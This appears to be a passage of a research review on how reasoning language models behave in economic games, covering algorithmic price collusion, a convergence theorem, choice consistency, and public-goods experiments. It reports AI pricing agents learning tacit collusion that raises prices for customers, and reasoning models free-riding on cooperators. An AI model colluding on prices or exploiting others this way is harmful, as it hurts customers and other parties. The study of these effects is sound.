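Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, cost about $0.30 a question with an OpenAI reasoning model. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question. If the cost of the extra reasoning in the first example fell 13-fold in a year, from 0.50 to about 0.04, the stake needed to justify it would fall from 10 to about 0.77.

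The figure is an average over five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and other methods give different estimates. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an earlier estimate of 24.5-fold a year for a set of mathematics problems and only 3.2-fold for AIME 2024. Roodman and Bye estimate that the decline also slows, from 66% a quarter when a level of performance is new to 32% two years later.

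A buyer who always wants the best available score doesn't get the full benefit of falling prices, because the best score keeps rising. Prices for the same score also vary widely at any given time. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied on its index at their top settings, but Astra cost $3.26 per task and Fable cost $7.63. Fable used almost three times as many output tokens. A lower price per token also doesn't shorten the wait. If a supplier's quotation expires in ten minutes, a setting that takes 19 minutes is too slow to use.

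## How does deliberating differ from learning by parameter updates?

A reasoning model in use adapts through the text in its context, whereas older learning agents change stored numbers after each result. Researchers have put both kinds of agent into the same pricing game, so we can compare how fast they adapt and what they end up charging.

### The pricing game

Two sellers offer similar products. In each period they set their prices at the same time, customers buy, and each seller collects a profit. Each product has a quality of 2 and costs 1 to supply. If the sellers charge p₁ and p₂, the share of customers who buy from seller 1 is

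q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/μ) / (e^((2 − p₁)/μ) + e^((2 − p₂)/μ) + e^(0/μ))

with μ = 0.25. Economists call this logit demand. The last term in the denominator stands for the outside option, which is to buy nothing and has a value of 0. A smaller μ would make customers quicker to switch to the cheaper seller. Seller 1's profit is (p₁ − 1) × q₁.

At the Nash price, about 1.47, neither seller can gain by changing its price alone. The monopoly price, about 1.92, maximises the sellers' joint profit. The profits below use unrounded prices:

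| Seller 1's price | Seller 2's price | Seller 1's profit | Seller 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 1.47 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| 1.92 | 1.92 | 0.337 | 0.337 |
| 1.66 | 1.92 | 0.412 | 0.201 |

When both charge 1.92, either seller can earn more for one period by undercutting. But the game repeats, so the other can retaliate. Let δ be the discount factor, the weight a seller gives to next period's profit relative to this period's. If a single price cut makes both sellers charge 1.47 forever after, cutting doesn't pay as long as

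δ ≥ (0.412 − 0.337) / (0.412 − 0.223) ≈ 0.4

Most of the experiments below set δ to 0.95, so sellers can in principle hold prices above the Nash price without any agreement, which is called tacit collusion. Charging 1.47 in every period is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, so theory alone doesn't determine which price will prevail.

### Learning by changing a table

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had pairs of Q-learning programs play this game. A Q-learner keeps a table with an estimated long-run value for each price in each situation. Here the situation is the pair of prices from the previous period. With 15 possible prices there are 225 situations, so the table has 3,375 values. After charging price p in situation s, the program sees its profit and the new situation s′, and updates one value:

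new Q(s, p) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, p) + α × [profit + δ × highest Q in s′]

The learning rate α sets how far one result moves the estimate.

Suppose both sellers charged 1.82 last period, and seller 1 now tries 1.66 while its rival stays at 1.82. Seller 1 earns 0.370 instead of the 0.330 it would have earned at 1.82. Say its table values this price cut at 6.20, and the best value in the situation it has just created is 6.00. With α = 0.15, the new value is

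0.85 × 6.20 + 0.15 × (0.370 + 0.95 × 6.00) = 5.27 + 0.91 = 6.18

The value falls because the cut, although it raised this period's profit, led to a situation with poorer prospects. The other 3,374 values stay the same.

The program usually charges the price with the highest value, but sometimes it picks one at random to gather information. The chance of a random pick starts at 1 and shrinks over time as e^(−βt), where β is a small constant. Calvano and colleagues treated learning as complete once both sellers' preferred prices in every situation had stayed the same for 100,000 periods. At the midpoint of the settings they tried, this took 850,000 periods on average. If prices changed every five minutes, that would take about eight years, though the simulation ran in seconds.

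The programs learned to charge high prices, although they had no instructions to collude and couldn't communicate. Their profits were 70 to 90% of the way from the Nash level to the monopoly level, depending on the settings, and 85% of the way in the main experiment. To find out why, Calvano and colleagues forced one seller to cut its price for a single period. If both had been charging 1.78, the other seller cut its own price by about 13% in response, and prices then usually climbed back within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut lowered the long-run profit of the seller that made it. When the programs were set to maximize only immediate profit, or had no record of past prices, most of the extra profit disappeared. High prices in the main experiment therefore seem to depend on the threat of retaliation.

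Later work disputes how general this result is. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*, Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025) cite a study in which enough random exploration eliminated collusion, and they see little evidence that Q-learning is widespread in real pricing. But *Learning to Charge More* (2025) describes a form of high pricing among Q-learners that tests for punishment can miss. The learning is also slow partly because each result changes only one value in the table. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that more advanced algorithms sometimes learned to collude much faster in the same game.

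A Q-learner learns a strategy that is largely specific to its partner. When Calvano and colleagues matched trained programs with new partners, the profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%. It then recovered to somewhat below its original level in under a tenth of the original learning time.

### Adapting by reading and writing

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, put reasoning models into the same game. Their agent was a 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had made by passing R1's reasoning abilities on to a smaller model. Before each round, software gave the model a prompt containing:

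- its role, its goal of maximising discounted profit, its cost and its discount factor
- its own prices, sales and profits, and its rival's prices, for up to 100 past rounds
- the pricing plan it had written in the previous round

The prompt didn't include the demand formula. The model had to reply with a price, a reason for it and a plan for future rounds.

Suppose both sellers have been charging 1.80, each earning 0.327, and the rival drops to 1.66. The agent's sales fall from 0.408 to 0.312, and its profit falls to 0.250. The next prompt contains these figures and the old plan, "hold at 1.80". In its trace, the model might connect the lost sales to the rival's cut, recall from economics texts that price wars hurt both sides, and compare matching the cut with waiting. It then answers with a price of 1.66 and a new plan to match the rival for three rounds, then try 1.80 again. The software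 saves the plan and the figures but not the trace. In the next round, the model reads the plan in a new prompt, with its parameters unchanged.

A trained Q-learner would also react to the cut at once, by looking up the price it has learned for the new situation. The two agents differ in how they correct a bad reaction. If matching cuts is the wrong response to this rival, the Q-learner needs repeated poor results to lower the value it assigns to matching. The reasoning agent can drop the policy after reading a few lines of history, though it may not.

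| | Q-learning seller | Reasoning seller |
|---|---|---|
| Where it stores experience | 3,375 numbers | The text of the price history and the plan |
| Speed of adaptation | 400,000 to several million periods to settle | A few hundred rounds in most conditions |
| Prior knowledge | None about the market | Whatever training put into the parameters, including textbook economics |
| Response to a changed rule | Has to discover the change through its profits | Can follow a new instruction in the next round, but has to infer a change that nobody mentions |
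| What survives a restart | The table, if someone saved it | The parameters, plus any history and plan that the software saved |
| What an outsider can inspect | Its price in every possible situation | The prompt, trace, plan and price in the rounds that took place |

The speeds aren't strictly comparable. Keppo and colleagues stopped a run once the sellers' prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds, a much looser test than the one for Q-learners, which requires 100,000 periods without a change in strategy. Q-learners also start raising prices long before their strategies settle. The reasoning agents are far slower in real time, since a full run of 1,000 rounds took two to three days of computing.

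The table adjusts slowly when costs change. For example, supplying the product might suddenly cost 1.20. With α = 0.15, each update keeps 85% of the old value, so the old estimate's weight takes 19 updates to drop below 5%. By then the program has nearly stopped exploring, so it may rarely revisit prices that used to look bad. A reasoning agent's prompt states its cost, so the owner only has to edit one line.

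The Q-learner is easier to examine completely than a reasoning agent. Calvano and colleagues knew what their programs did and what they would do in any other situation, and they suggest that competition authorities could test pricing programs this way. An outsider can show a reasoning agent invented price histories and see how it responds, but even with 15 prices, there are about 10²³⁵ possible histories of 100 rounds. The agent's trace contains reasons in words, which the Q-learner's table does not, but it covers only the round in which the model wrote it.

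### What the reasoning sellers charged

Keppo and colleagues ran each condition ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds. They told patient agents that their discount factor was 0.95 and short-sighted ones that it was 0. The table shows how prices compared with the two-seller Nash price of 1.47:

| Sellers | Rounds until prices converged | Price | Above 1.47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two short-sighted | 159 | 1.47 | about 0% |
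| Two patient | 195 | 1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 141 | 1.62 | 10% |
| One with the rival's prices, one without | 151 | 1.58 | 7% |
| One with 32 billion parameters, one with 14 billion | 458 | 1.78 | 21% |
| One patient, one frozen Q-learner | never | 1.51 | 2% |
| One patient, one adaptive Q-learner | never | 1.58 | 8% |

If both patient agents charge 1.80, their profits are about 91% of the way from the Nash level to the monopoly level, compared with 85% for the Q-learners.

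The results for patience and data go in the direction the theory predicts. Retaliation doesn't deter a short-sighted seller, so it undercuts. In one typical run, it settled at about 1.60 and its patient rival at 1.65. However, the retaliation model implies that collusion requires both sellers to be patient, so it predicts a price of 1.47 and doesn't explain the remaining 10%.

Missing data weakens retaliation in a different way. If a seller notices only one price cut in ten, its rival needs a discount factor of about 0.87, rather than 0.4, to be better off keeping its price high. In a typical run, the agent that couldn't see its rival's prices stayed at 1.60, while the better-informed agent tested higher prices, got no response and settled at 1.55. The uninformed agent could have inferred something about its rival's price from its own sales, but only by working out the demand formula.

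A difference in model size slowed the agents down but barely lowered the price. The larger model held its price steady early on, and the smaller one tried many prices before following the larger one. A weaker competitor therefore doesn't necessarily protect customers.

#### More sellers

Keppo and colleagues also tested groups of three, four and five patient agents. They compared every result with 1.47, but the Nash price falls as sellers enter. The last two columns correct for this by applying the demand formula to each number of sellers:

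| Sellers | Rounds until prices converged | Price | Above 1.47 | Nash price for this number | Above that price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 195 | 1.80 | 22% | 1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | 208 | 2.00 | 36% | 1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | 542 | 1.63 | 11% | 1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | never | 1.51 | 3% | 1.31 | 15% |

The monopoly price for three sellers is exactly 2.00, so that group reached full collusion. The five sellers never converged, but their prices were well above the competitive level for five sellers. Adding sellers weakened collusion among these agents less than the published percentages suggest. For comparison, the Q-learners' profit gain fell from 85% with two sellers to 64% with three and 56% with four.

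#### Why the mixed pairs failed to collude

Keppo and colleagues first trained pairs of Q-learners against each other. They then matched one Q-learner with a reasoning agent and either froze the Q-learner's table or let the Q-learner keep updating it. Prices kept changing in both cases. The reasoning agent held its price for a while, in one run giving the reason as "to maintain stability", and then cut it when the Q-learner kept jumping between prices. Keppo and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of agent can't interpret each other's signals, and that a mix of algorithms may protect competition.

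The experiment doesn't fully support that explanation. Calvano and colleagues found that a trained Q-learner loses most of its collusive profit with any new partner, even another Q-learner, and regaining it could take far longer than 1,000 rounds. The researchers would also have needed to match Q-learners from different pairs for 1,000 rounds to separate the effect of a different algorithm from that of an unfamiliar partner. Their Q-learner may also have been poorly trained, because it makes only about 250 random choices in total under their reported exploration setting, β = 0.004, compared with about 250,000 under Calvano and colleagues' main setting.

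The 2% and 8% figures also come from a different measure. For runs that didn't converge, including those with five sellers, Keppo and colleagues report the lowest price in the final round, while the other figures are averages. This makes the markets that didn't converge look more competitive than they were.

#### What the agents' explanations can show

Many of the agents' written explanations mention price wars. One patient agent justified a price of 1.79 as "ensuring long-term sustainability by avoiding a potential price war", and the larger model in the unequal pair mentioned them 97 times before round 345. Keppo and colleagues warn that such passages don't identify the mechanism behind the prices. The agents may have reasoned their way to high prices or reproduced something from their training data, and the experiment can't show which.

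Two details of the design add to this doubt. The model had to give its price before its reason, so some explanations may justify a price it had already written down. The main experiments also used the same cost and discount factor as Calvano and colleagues' well-known paper, and both numbers appeared in the prompt. In a preliminary one-round test, the researchers had changed the parameters to rule out memorised answers, and the model still came within 5% of the correct price in 88 of 100 attempts with two sellers. This shows that the model can calculate a price when it has the formula, but not how it chose prices without one.

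#### A stronger model with less sensible prices

Keppo and colleagues repeated some conditions with GPT-5-mini, a 2025 OpenAI model, using five runs each. Two patient agents coordinated on a price of 2.31, which is 57% above the Nash price and 20% above the monopoly price. This was bad for customers, but because the price was above the monopoly level, each seller earned only about 0.239, barely more than the 0.223 it would get from ordinary competition.

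Two short-sighted GPT-5-mini agents went to the opposite extreme and charged 1.05, just above cost. Either one could have more than tripled its immediate profit by raising its price to about 1.33, so they weren't following their instructions.

When the researchers added one instruction telling patient agents using the same model to avoid collusion, without explaining how, the average price fell from 2.31 to 1.04, well below the competitive price. A Q-learner cannot read such an instruction. But a firm that profits from high prices has little reason to add it.

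### A theorem about agents that learn from the record

When several learners interact, each one's learning changes the problem that the others face. Q-learning has no general guarantee of settling down in such games, so Calvano and colleagues could only check afterwards that their programs had done so. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, proves a guarantee for a certain class of agents. A "reasonably reasoning" agent does two things:

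- It assigns probabilities to the strategies that the others might be following and updates them correctly, by Bayes' rule, as it sees more of the game.
- Its plan eventually becomes, and stays, almost as good as the best reply to those beliefs, at least along the course that the game actually takes.

If every player is like this and learns to predict how the game will continue, then with probability 1 play eventually stays close to an approximate Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game.

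In the proof, a strategy is a rule that gives a choice, or a probability for each choice, after every possible history. A rival that changes its price often can still follow one fixed rule, such as "match any cut for three rounds, then return to 1.80". A reasoning model with fixed parameters and a fixed prompt template also follows one fixed rule, however much its prices vary, so its rivals are learning about a strategy that does not change.

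Language models sample their outputs, so Kang doesn't assume that they always find the best reply. The theorem's main example is an agent that draws one guess about its rival's strategy, according to its current probabilities, and plays the best reply to that guess. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, this costs the agent at most

1 − Σ pₖ²

where pₖ is the probability it gives to strategy k. If it thinks the rival matches cuts with probability 0.7 and ignores them with probability 0.3, the loss is at most 1 − 0.49 − 0.09 = 0.42. At 0.99 and 0.01, the limit is about 0.02. As the agent becomes surer of its rival's strategy, random sampling matters less and less.

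#### What the proof assumes

The game must not belong to a class that includes rock-paper-scissors, and the pricing game doesn't. An agent's beliefs must also never rule out anything that can happen. An agent that samples guesses needs a finite list of candidate strategies that includes its rival's true strategy. Play must eventually reveal that strategy, or narrow the list to strategies for which the agent would choose the same plan. The agent must then carry out the plan it selects.

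The condition on the list is the hardest of these to satisfy. If the rival is another language model with its own prompt, its true strategy is probably too complicated to match any short description exactly. It is also uncertain how closely language models follow Bayes' rule. Kang cites theoretical and experimental work suggesting that they approximate it when they learn from a prompt, but also studies in which the models' decisions didn't fit their stated beliefs.

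Even if the assumptions hold, the theorem doesn't establish how long convergence takes or which equilibrium the agents reach. In the pricing game, charging 1.47 in every period is an equilibrium, and so is charging 1.92 under the threat of retaliation, so a market that meets the assumptions could be fully competitive or fully collusive. Kang proves separately that agents that only predict the rival's next move and reply to it end up at an equilibrium of the single-round game, which here means 1.47. The short-sighted GPT-5-mini agents were at 1.05, well below that, so they either broke an assumption or needed more time.

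#### The test with Qwen

Kang tested the theory on Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, in five repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a game about store promotions. Two copies of the model played each other for at least 200 rounds, 20 times per condition. The parameters never changed, so any learning took place in the context. Kang compared three procedures and scored rounds 190 to 200:

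| Procedure | Any equilibrium behaviour | A specified cooperative pattern | The same pattern, payoffs unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose directly, with reasoning switched off | 100% in four games, 0% in one | 0% | 0–10% |
| Predict the rival's next move, then choose | 100% | 0% | 0–15% |
| Guess the rival's strategy, then choose the best plan | 100% | 99.5–100% | 73–79% |

The middle column matters most because cooperation there depends on the threat of future retaliation. Only the agents that guessed a whole strategy sustained cooperation. In the last column, these agents also had to learn their payoffs from noisy results, but still did far better than the others.

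The test is less demanding than these scores suggest. For the cooperative pattern, the prompt described the strategy and told each agent to expect the other to follow it, so the experiment shows that the agents could carry out a cooperative plan but doesn't test whether they would discover one. Ordinary software also held the list of strategies, simulated how each would perform against the model's guess, and picked the best. No condition let Qwen simply write its usual trace and then choose, so the results are stronger evidence for the combination of model and program than for reasoning models alone.

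### When text and numbers mix

The plan that Keppo and colleagues' agents passed from round to round is a small memory. If the software saves such notes permanently, they can shape decisions months later, even after a restart, so mistakes last longer. For example, an agent that raises its price once, sees no response and writes "this rival never follows increases" may never try again, and so never get evidence against the note. A Q-learner that has stopped exploring can get stuck in the same way, but a person can find and delete a false sentence much more easily than a false value in a table.

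Kang's list of strategies is a simple strategy library. A firm's software could also record the average profit from each strategy and favour the one with the highest average. The strategies would still be text and the model's parameters still wouldn't change, but the system would adapt by updating a table of numbers, as in Q-learning. Selection among prompts, as in Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market, can also change behaviour without any agent learning from its results.

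A firm could also fine-tune the model while using it, for example by running reinforcement learning every night on the day's profits. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies*, survey simulated economies and find that systems with such self-evolving agents are still rare. Nightly training would undermine the reassurance in Kang's theorem, because rivals would be learning about a rule that the firm keeps changing from outside the game. It would also store experience in billions of parameters instead of the readable history, so erasing the agent's notes would no longer restore its original behaviour.

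## Do reasoning models make different choices?

Models often choose differently with reasoning on than with it off, even when the options and payoffs are the same. When a model chooses alone, reasoning mostly makes its choices more consistent and moves them towards the highest average payoff. In games where players can help each other by giving up some of their own payoff, reasoning has usually made models less generous, but the size of this effect varies greatly between models.

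### Consistency, risk and framing

Choices are consistent if they don't contradict each other. A buyer who prefers supplier A to B, B to C, and C to A is inconsistent. Someone could charge the buyer a small fee for each switch to a preferred supplier, and after three switches the buyer would be back with the original supplier, having paid three fees.

Risk aversion means preferring a sure amount to a gamble that pays more on average. A 40% chance of 55 pays 22 on average, so a buyer who takes a sure 20 instead is risk-averse. That buyer can still be consistent. If it values each amount of money at the square root of that amount, the sure 20 is worth 4.47 and the gamble is worth 0.4 × 7.42 = 2.97. The prize would have to be 125 for the two options to be worth the same.

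A framing effect occurs when the description of a choice changes the decision. For example, a buyer might accept a supplier that is "on time for 95% of orders" and reject one that is "late for one order in twenty".

The STEER benchmark, which appeared in 2024, tests models on ideas like these. *Reasoning Like an Economist* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as about 600,000 multiple-choice questions in 48 categories, from arithmetic and probability to psychological biases and game theory. Such a test shows whether a model can pick the textbook answer, but not what it would choose when no option has been marked as correct.

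### One agent with its reasoning switched on and off

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) gave models choices to make. They tested Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, whose reasoning they could switch on and off. They also compared the reasoning and ordinary versions of Olmo3-7B, and included Llama 3.1 models, which have no reasoning mode.

They first checked four conditions that together make an agent's choices equivalent to maximising some expected value:

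- **Completeness.** The model chooses between $100 today and $105 tomorrow, and then sees the same options in the opposite order. Its choice should stay the same.
- **Transitivity.** Its choices among three options should not form a circle.
- **Continuity.** The model chooses between a sure $20 and a gamble that pays $30 or $10. As the chance of $30 rises from 0 to 100% in steps of 5, it should switch to the gamble once and not switch back.
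- **Independence.** If it prefers $30 to $20, it should also prefer a 67% chance of $30 to a 67% chance of $20 when the other 33% pays $10 either way.

Models with reasoning met these conditions more often, across model families and sizes. But the prompts in the continuity and independence tests told the model to maximise its money, so those two tests partly measure how well it does the arithmetic for a goal it was given. Tak and colleagues conclude that using models without reasoning in economic settings is "fundamentally ungrounded", which is a strong conclusion given that their evidence comes mainly from models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

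The risk test stated no goal and had the model choose between a sure amount and a gamble whose average payoff was between 15% lower and 15% higher. For example, a 40% chance of winning 55 has an average payoff of 22, which is 10% more than a sure 20. With reasoning on, Qwen3-4B switched sharply from the sure amount to the gamble at about the point where the average payoffs were equal. Models without reasoning often gambled at about the same rate whichever option had the higher average payoff.

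Reasoning didn't bring every kind of choice into line:

| Choice | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| A sure amount or a gamble | Often barely follows the average payoffs | Qwen3 follows them closely |
| A coin flip with a gain and a loss | Several models respond erratically, some accepting more often as the loss grows | Qwen3 gives gains and losses about equal weight |
| Known or unknown odds | Most models strongly prefer known odds | Most still do |
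| A price to buy or to sell the same object | Selling price below buying price | Selling price still below buying price |
| Money now or more money later | Only Qwen3-8B behaves clearly as theory predicts | Qwen3-8B still does, but Qwen3-4B asks for less compensation for longer waits |

The clearest framing effect is the difference between buying and selling prices. People tend to ask more for an object they own than they would pay for it. Qwen3-4B did the opposite, even with reasoning on. For items such as a mug or an umbrella, it would pay $7.89 on average but sell for $5.17. A trader who bought from it and sold back to it would make $2.72 each time, so the model can be exploited in the same way as the buyer going round in a circle. Telling the model that the object was a gift and that someone else wanted to buy it did not close the gap. Tak and colleagues suggest that training models to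 be helpful leads them to ask for a "fair" price instead of a profitable one.

Reasoning also moved the models towards a particular attitude to risk that nobody had asked for. Preferring a gamble that pays 22 on average to a sure 20 makes sense for a firm that makes thousands of small purchases, but less sense for one that would go bankrupt if the gamble failed. The model has no information about which kind of firm it is working for unless somebody includes it in the prompt.

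#### Induced emotion

Tak and colleagues then tried to give the models emotions in two ways. One was to prompt the model to pretend to feel an emotion such as fear. The other was to add a pattern of numbers, derived from emotional text, to the model's internal numbers as it ran.

Both methods made choices slightly less consistent, and stronger doses reduced consistency further. With reasoning on, the fear prompt made Qwen3-4B almost stop gambling, however good the odds, and the anger prompt made it accept gambles that lose money on average. The internal method had smaller and less reliable effects, but with it the model's choices still depended on the payoffs, as a frightened person's would.

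Reasoning made the models more sensitive to induced emotion. Without reasoning, the emotion often changed little besides a model's tone, but a model that reasoned could generate arguments for the choice that fit the emotion. For example, Qwen3-8B was indifferent between $100 today and $105 tomorrow until it was prompted to act afraid. It then reasoned that a fearful person would want security and chose the $100.

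The prompt results don't show that emotion overpowers a model's judgement, because a model told to act afraid is following instructions when it does so. The results still matter to a firm that gives its purchasing agent a personality. Telling a reasoning model to be "cautious and anxious" could change what the firm buys, not just the style of the agent's writing.

### The public goods game

Games add other players, whose choices affect what each player earns. In a public goods game, each player decides how much to pay into a shared pot. The organiser multiplies the pot and divides it equally, including among those who paid nothing. If each of N players starts with e and player i contributes cᵢ, then player i ends up with

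(e − cᵢ) + α × (sum of all contributions) / N

where α is the multiplier. Each unit that a player contributes returns α/N to that player. When α is more than 1 but less than N, contributing makes the group richer and the contributor poorer.

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, used groups of four with 100 points each and a multiplier of 2. A player had to contribute all 100 points or keep them:

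| Other players who contribute | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from keeping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 150 |
| 2 | 150 | 200 |
| 3 | 200 | 250 |

Keeping the points earns a player 50 more than contributing them, whatever the others do, so it is the dominant strategy. But if all four players keep their points, each gets 100 instead of the 200 they would get if all four contributed.

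That conclusion holds for a single round. If the game may continue, the threat of retaliation can sustain contributions, just as it can sustain high prices in the pricing game. If one defection permanently ends all contributions, a defector gets 250 once and 100 a round after that, instead of 200 a round. Contributing is the better choice if the chance of another round is at least one in three. Li and Shirado told the models that future interaction was uncertain, so the payoffs alone didn't determine whether contributing was the better choice.

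#### Adding steps to one model

In their first experiment, Li and Shirado had GPT-4o play one round, 100 times per condition. It contributed in 96% of trials when it answered without reasoning steps. Requiring five or six steps before the answer reduced that rate by about 60%, and with fifteen steps the rate was 33%.

GPT-4o's parameters were the same in every condition, so the added steps must have caused the change. The steps did more than work out payoffs. In a five-step example, the last step was about allowing for uncertainty and "maximizing self-interest". That goal appears nowhere in the game's instructions, so the model added it and then acted on it.

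In another condition, GPT-4o answered, was asked to reflect on its answer and consider the outcomes, and then answered again. This lowered cooperation by 58%. The result is weaker evidence, because models often change their answers when asked to review them, as Huang and colleagues found with arithmetic. Since 96% of the first answers were cooperative, almost any change would count as a move towards selfishness.

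#### Five pairs of models

The second experiment compared five pairs of reasoning and non-reasoning models. For two pairs, the researchers used a single model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Qwen3-30B, and switched its reasoning on and off. The other three pairs were separate models from the same company. Besides the public goods game, the models played a dictator game, in which they could give any part of 100 points to a partner who had none, and a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players could keep 100 points or give them to the other, who would receive 200.

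| Pair, without → with reasoning | Average gift out of 100 | Cooperation in prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation in public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, off → on | 41 → 32 | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |
| Qwen3-30B, off → on | 50 → 10 | 100% → 0% | 64% → 0% |
| GPT-4o → o1 | 50 → 42 | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 47 → 30 | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 49 → 28 | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |

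Every number falls with reasoning. In the dictator game, the giver obviously loses exactly the amount given, so better arithmetic can't explain why models gave less. Reasoning seems to have changed the models' goal, at least some of the time. In 16% of trials, o1 gave nothing, and its average of 42 implies that it gave about half in the rest.

Reasoning made some models less willing to punish unfairness at their own expense, but not all. Li and Shirado let a model spend 6 points to take 30 from a player who had robbed someone else. The punisher gains nothing, so a model that only maximised its own payoff would never punish. GPT-4o punished in 98% of trials and o1 in 59%, and Qwen3-30B dropped from 100% to 59% when its reasoning was on. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 97% to 100%, and DeepSeek-R1 punished slightly more than V3. With reasoning, these two also held out for a larger share of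 another player's points, although refusing an offer left them with nothing. "Calculated greed" is therefore a poor description of Claude, which with reasoning on gave a little less but punished unfairness towards strangers in every trial.

#### What happened to the groups

In the third experiment, groups of four played ten rounds, with every mixture of GPT-4o and o1. All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average and all-o1 groups earned 740. These totals appear to be the group's gain over keeping the points, which can be at most 400 a round, or 4,000 in all. If so, all-GPT-4o groups collected 98% of the possible gain and all-o1 groups less than 19%.

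In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o in the early rounds by free-riding on it. GPT-4o then contributed less and o1 contributed a little more. Groups with two agents of each model began at a cooperation rate of 57.5% and ended below 50%. Each o1 agent did well compared with the other agents in its group, but groups with more o1 agents earned less.

### When agents can reward and punish

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, ran a longer game with seven copies of one model over 15 rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens a round, and contributions were multiplied by 1.6. Before contributing, agents chose between two groups. In one group, members could spend further tokens to reward or punish each other, and each token spent either raised another member's payoff by 1 or lowered it by 3.

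| Model | Average contribution out of 20 | Choices of 5 tokens or fewer | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
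| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |

Llama contributed 94% of its tokens, slightly more than people did in the experiment that the researchers adapted. The five reasoning entries averaged 48%, which fits the usual summary that reasoning models contribute less than half, but o3-mini contributed at least half at both medium and high effort.

Within o3-mini, contributions rose with reasoning effort, from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6. They should have fallen if deliberation made models selfish. The high-effort figure is weak evidence because it comes from a single run in which cooperation swung up and down. Still, this is the only comparison here that varies the amount of reasoning in one model, and the trend is the opposite of what the paper's title suggests.

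At high effort, o3-mini agents punished each other so much that they ended up worse off than if nobody had contributed or punished. In that case, each agent would have received 40 tokens a round. Each contributed token adds 0.6 to the group's total, and rewards only move tokens between agents, so an average contribution of 12.6 should have raised each agent's payoff to about 47.5. The actual payoff was 37.0, so punishment, which destroys one of the punisher's tokens and three of the target's, must have reduced each agent's payoff by about 10 tokens a round.

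In their written justifications, agents whose cooperation declined over time also cited the Nash equilibrium far more often than agents whose cooperation grew. One o1-mini agent wrote that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". But Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues asked every agent for a justification, so even the models without reasoning training produced some reasoning in text. The experiment therefore compares different kinds of models more than it compares reasoning with no reasoning.

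### How far ahead do models think?

Another group of studies measures how many steps of "I think that they think" a model goes through. The standard test is the beauty contest, in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100 and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. If the others choose at random, the average will be about 50 and the best pick is 33 (level 1). A player who expects everyone else to pick 33 picks 22 (level 2), and one who expects everyone else to pick 22 picks 15 (level 3). Repeating this reasoning leads to 0, the Nash equilibrium.

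In *LLMs as Strategic Agents*, Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli (2025) tested eight models on this game and two others, including a payoff table invented so that no model could have memorised the answer. When told their opponent's level, most models could work out the best reply even at deep levels, and reasoning models did so more accurately. When not told the level, models usually stopped at level 3 or 4.

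Stopping early can be sensible because the best pick depends on what the others do, and people rarely play 0. Several models adjusted their play to their opponents. With reasoning on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically played at level 2 against humans and went straight to the equilibrium against experts. With reasoning off, it played at level 3 against humans and level 4 against experts. Reasoning made its play depend more on the opponent, but deeper only against experts. Both versions wrote out steps because the prompt asked for them, so this compares trained reasoning with prompted reasoning.

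In a second game, each of two players requests between 11 and 20 shekels and receives that amount, plus a bonus of 20 if they request exactly one less than the other player. Players always have a reason to undercut each other by one, so the equilibrium requires them to randomise. The models often discussed this equilibrium correctly but then kept choosing the same one or two numbers, and a higher temperature made little difference. An opponent who noticed the habit could often collect the bonus.

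Jia, Yuan and colleagues, in *LLM Strategic Reasoning*, estimated the reasoning depth of 22 models from their choices in 13 games. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 led overall, but their lead varied by game. R1 scored 3.55 in the basic cooperation game, where its non-reasoning relative V3 scored 0.18, but 0.08 in the basic competitive game, below V3's 0.14. Longer reasoning traces didn't reliably lead to better decisions.

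The depth score also assumes that every player cares only about its own payoff. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates to help the other player therefore looks the same as one who hasn't reasoned about the game. Low scores in such games are ambiguous for this reason, including o1's 0.14 in the basic version.

#### A missed shortcut

The beauty contest is much simpler to solve with only two players. Suppose they pick a and b, where a is the lower number. The target is two thirds of the average, or (a + b)/3. This is below the midpoint between the picks, (a + b)/2, so the lower number always wins. A player therefore can't do better than picking 0, whatever the opponent picks.

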